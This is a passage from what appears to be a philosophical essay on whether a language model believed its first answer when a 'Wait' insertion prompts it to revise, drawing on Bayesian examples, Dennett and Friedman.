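Even a strongly held answer may give way to a careful recount, so an experimenter who wants to measure how firmly the model held its answer should use weaker evidence. A hint that is five times as likely if the answer is three as if it is two should lower confidence in two from 95% to 79%, which leaves the answer unchanged. If the model had been only 60% confident, the same hint should lower its confidence to 23% and reverse the answer.

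A change without any hint or finding is better evidence that the model had no settled belief. In the earlier example, the model answers three in 80 runs out of 100 and two in the other 20. If "Wait" made the model draw a new answer independently of the first, an answer of two would become three 80% of the time, and an answer of three would become two only 20% of the time. The twos would seem very easy to change, but only because the model usually answers three.

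The stated answer may also have been more precise than the belief, as in Dennett's example of the baked beans. The students in Basel were typically wrong by about 130 years. Someone who dated an event to 1750 probably didn't believe it happened in exactly that year, but may have believed it happened in the eighteenth century. A second estimate of 1770 would leave that belief unchanged.

Resistance to change is no better as a simple measure of belief. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, a model kept its first answer more often when that answer was visible to it, even though seeing the answer added no evidence about the question. An answer can therefore survive "Wait" because the model can see it. A model can also abandon an answer it had good grounds for.

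To find out whether the model believed its first answer, we have to apply the earlier tests of use and coherence to the trace before the insertion. If the answer "two" passed them, the later change to "three" was a revision. If the model treated "two" as provisional, the "Wait" only prolonged an unfinished inquiry, and the model came to believe that there are three r's without ever having believed that there were two. Friedman's definition has the same consequence, because a person can re-check only a question they have already settled.
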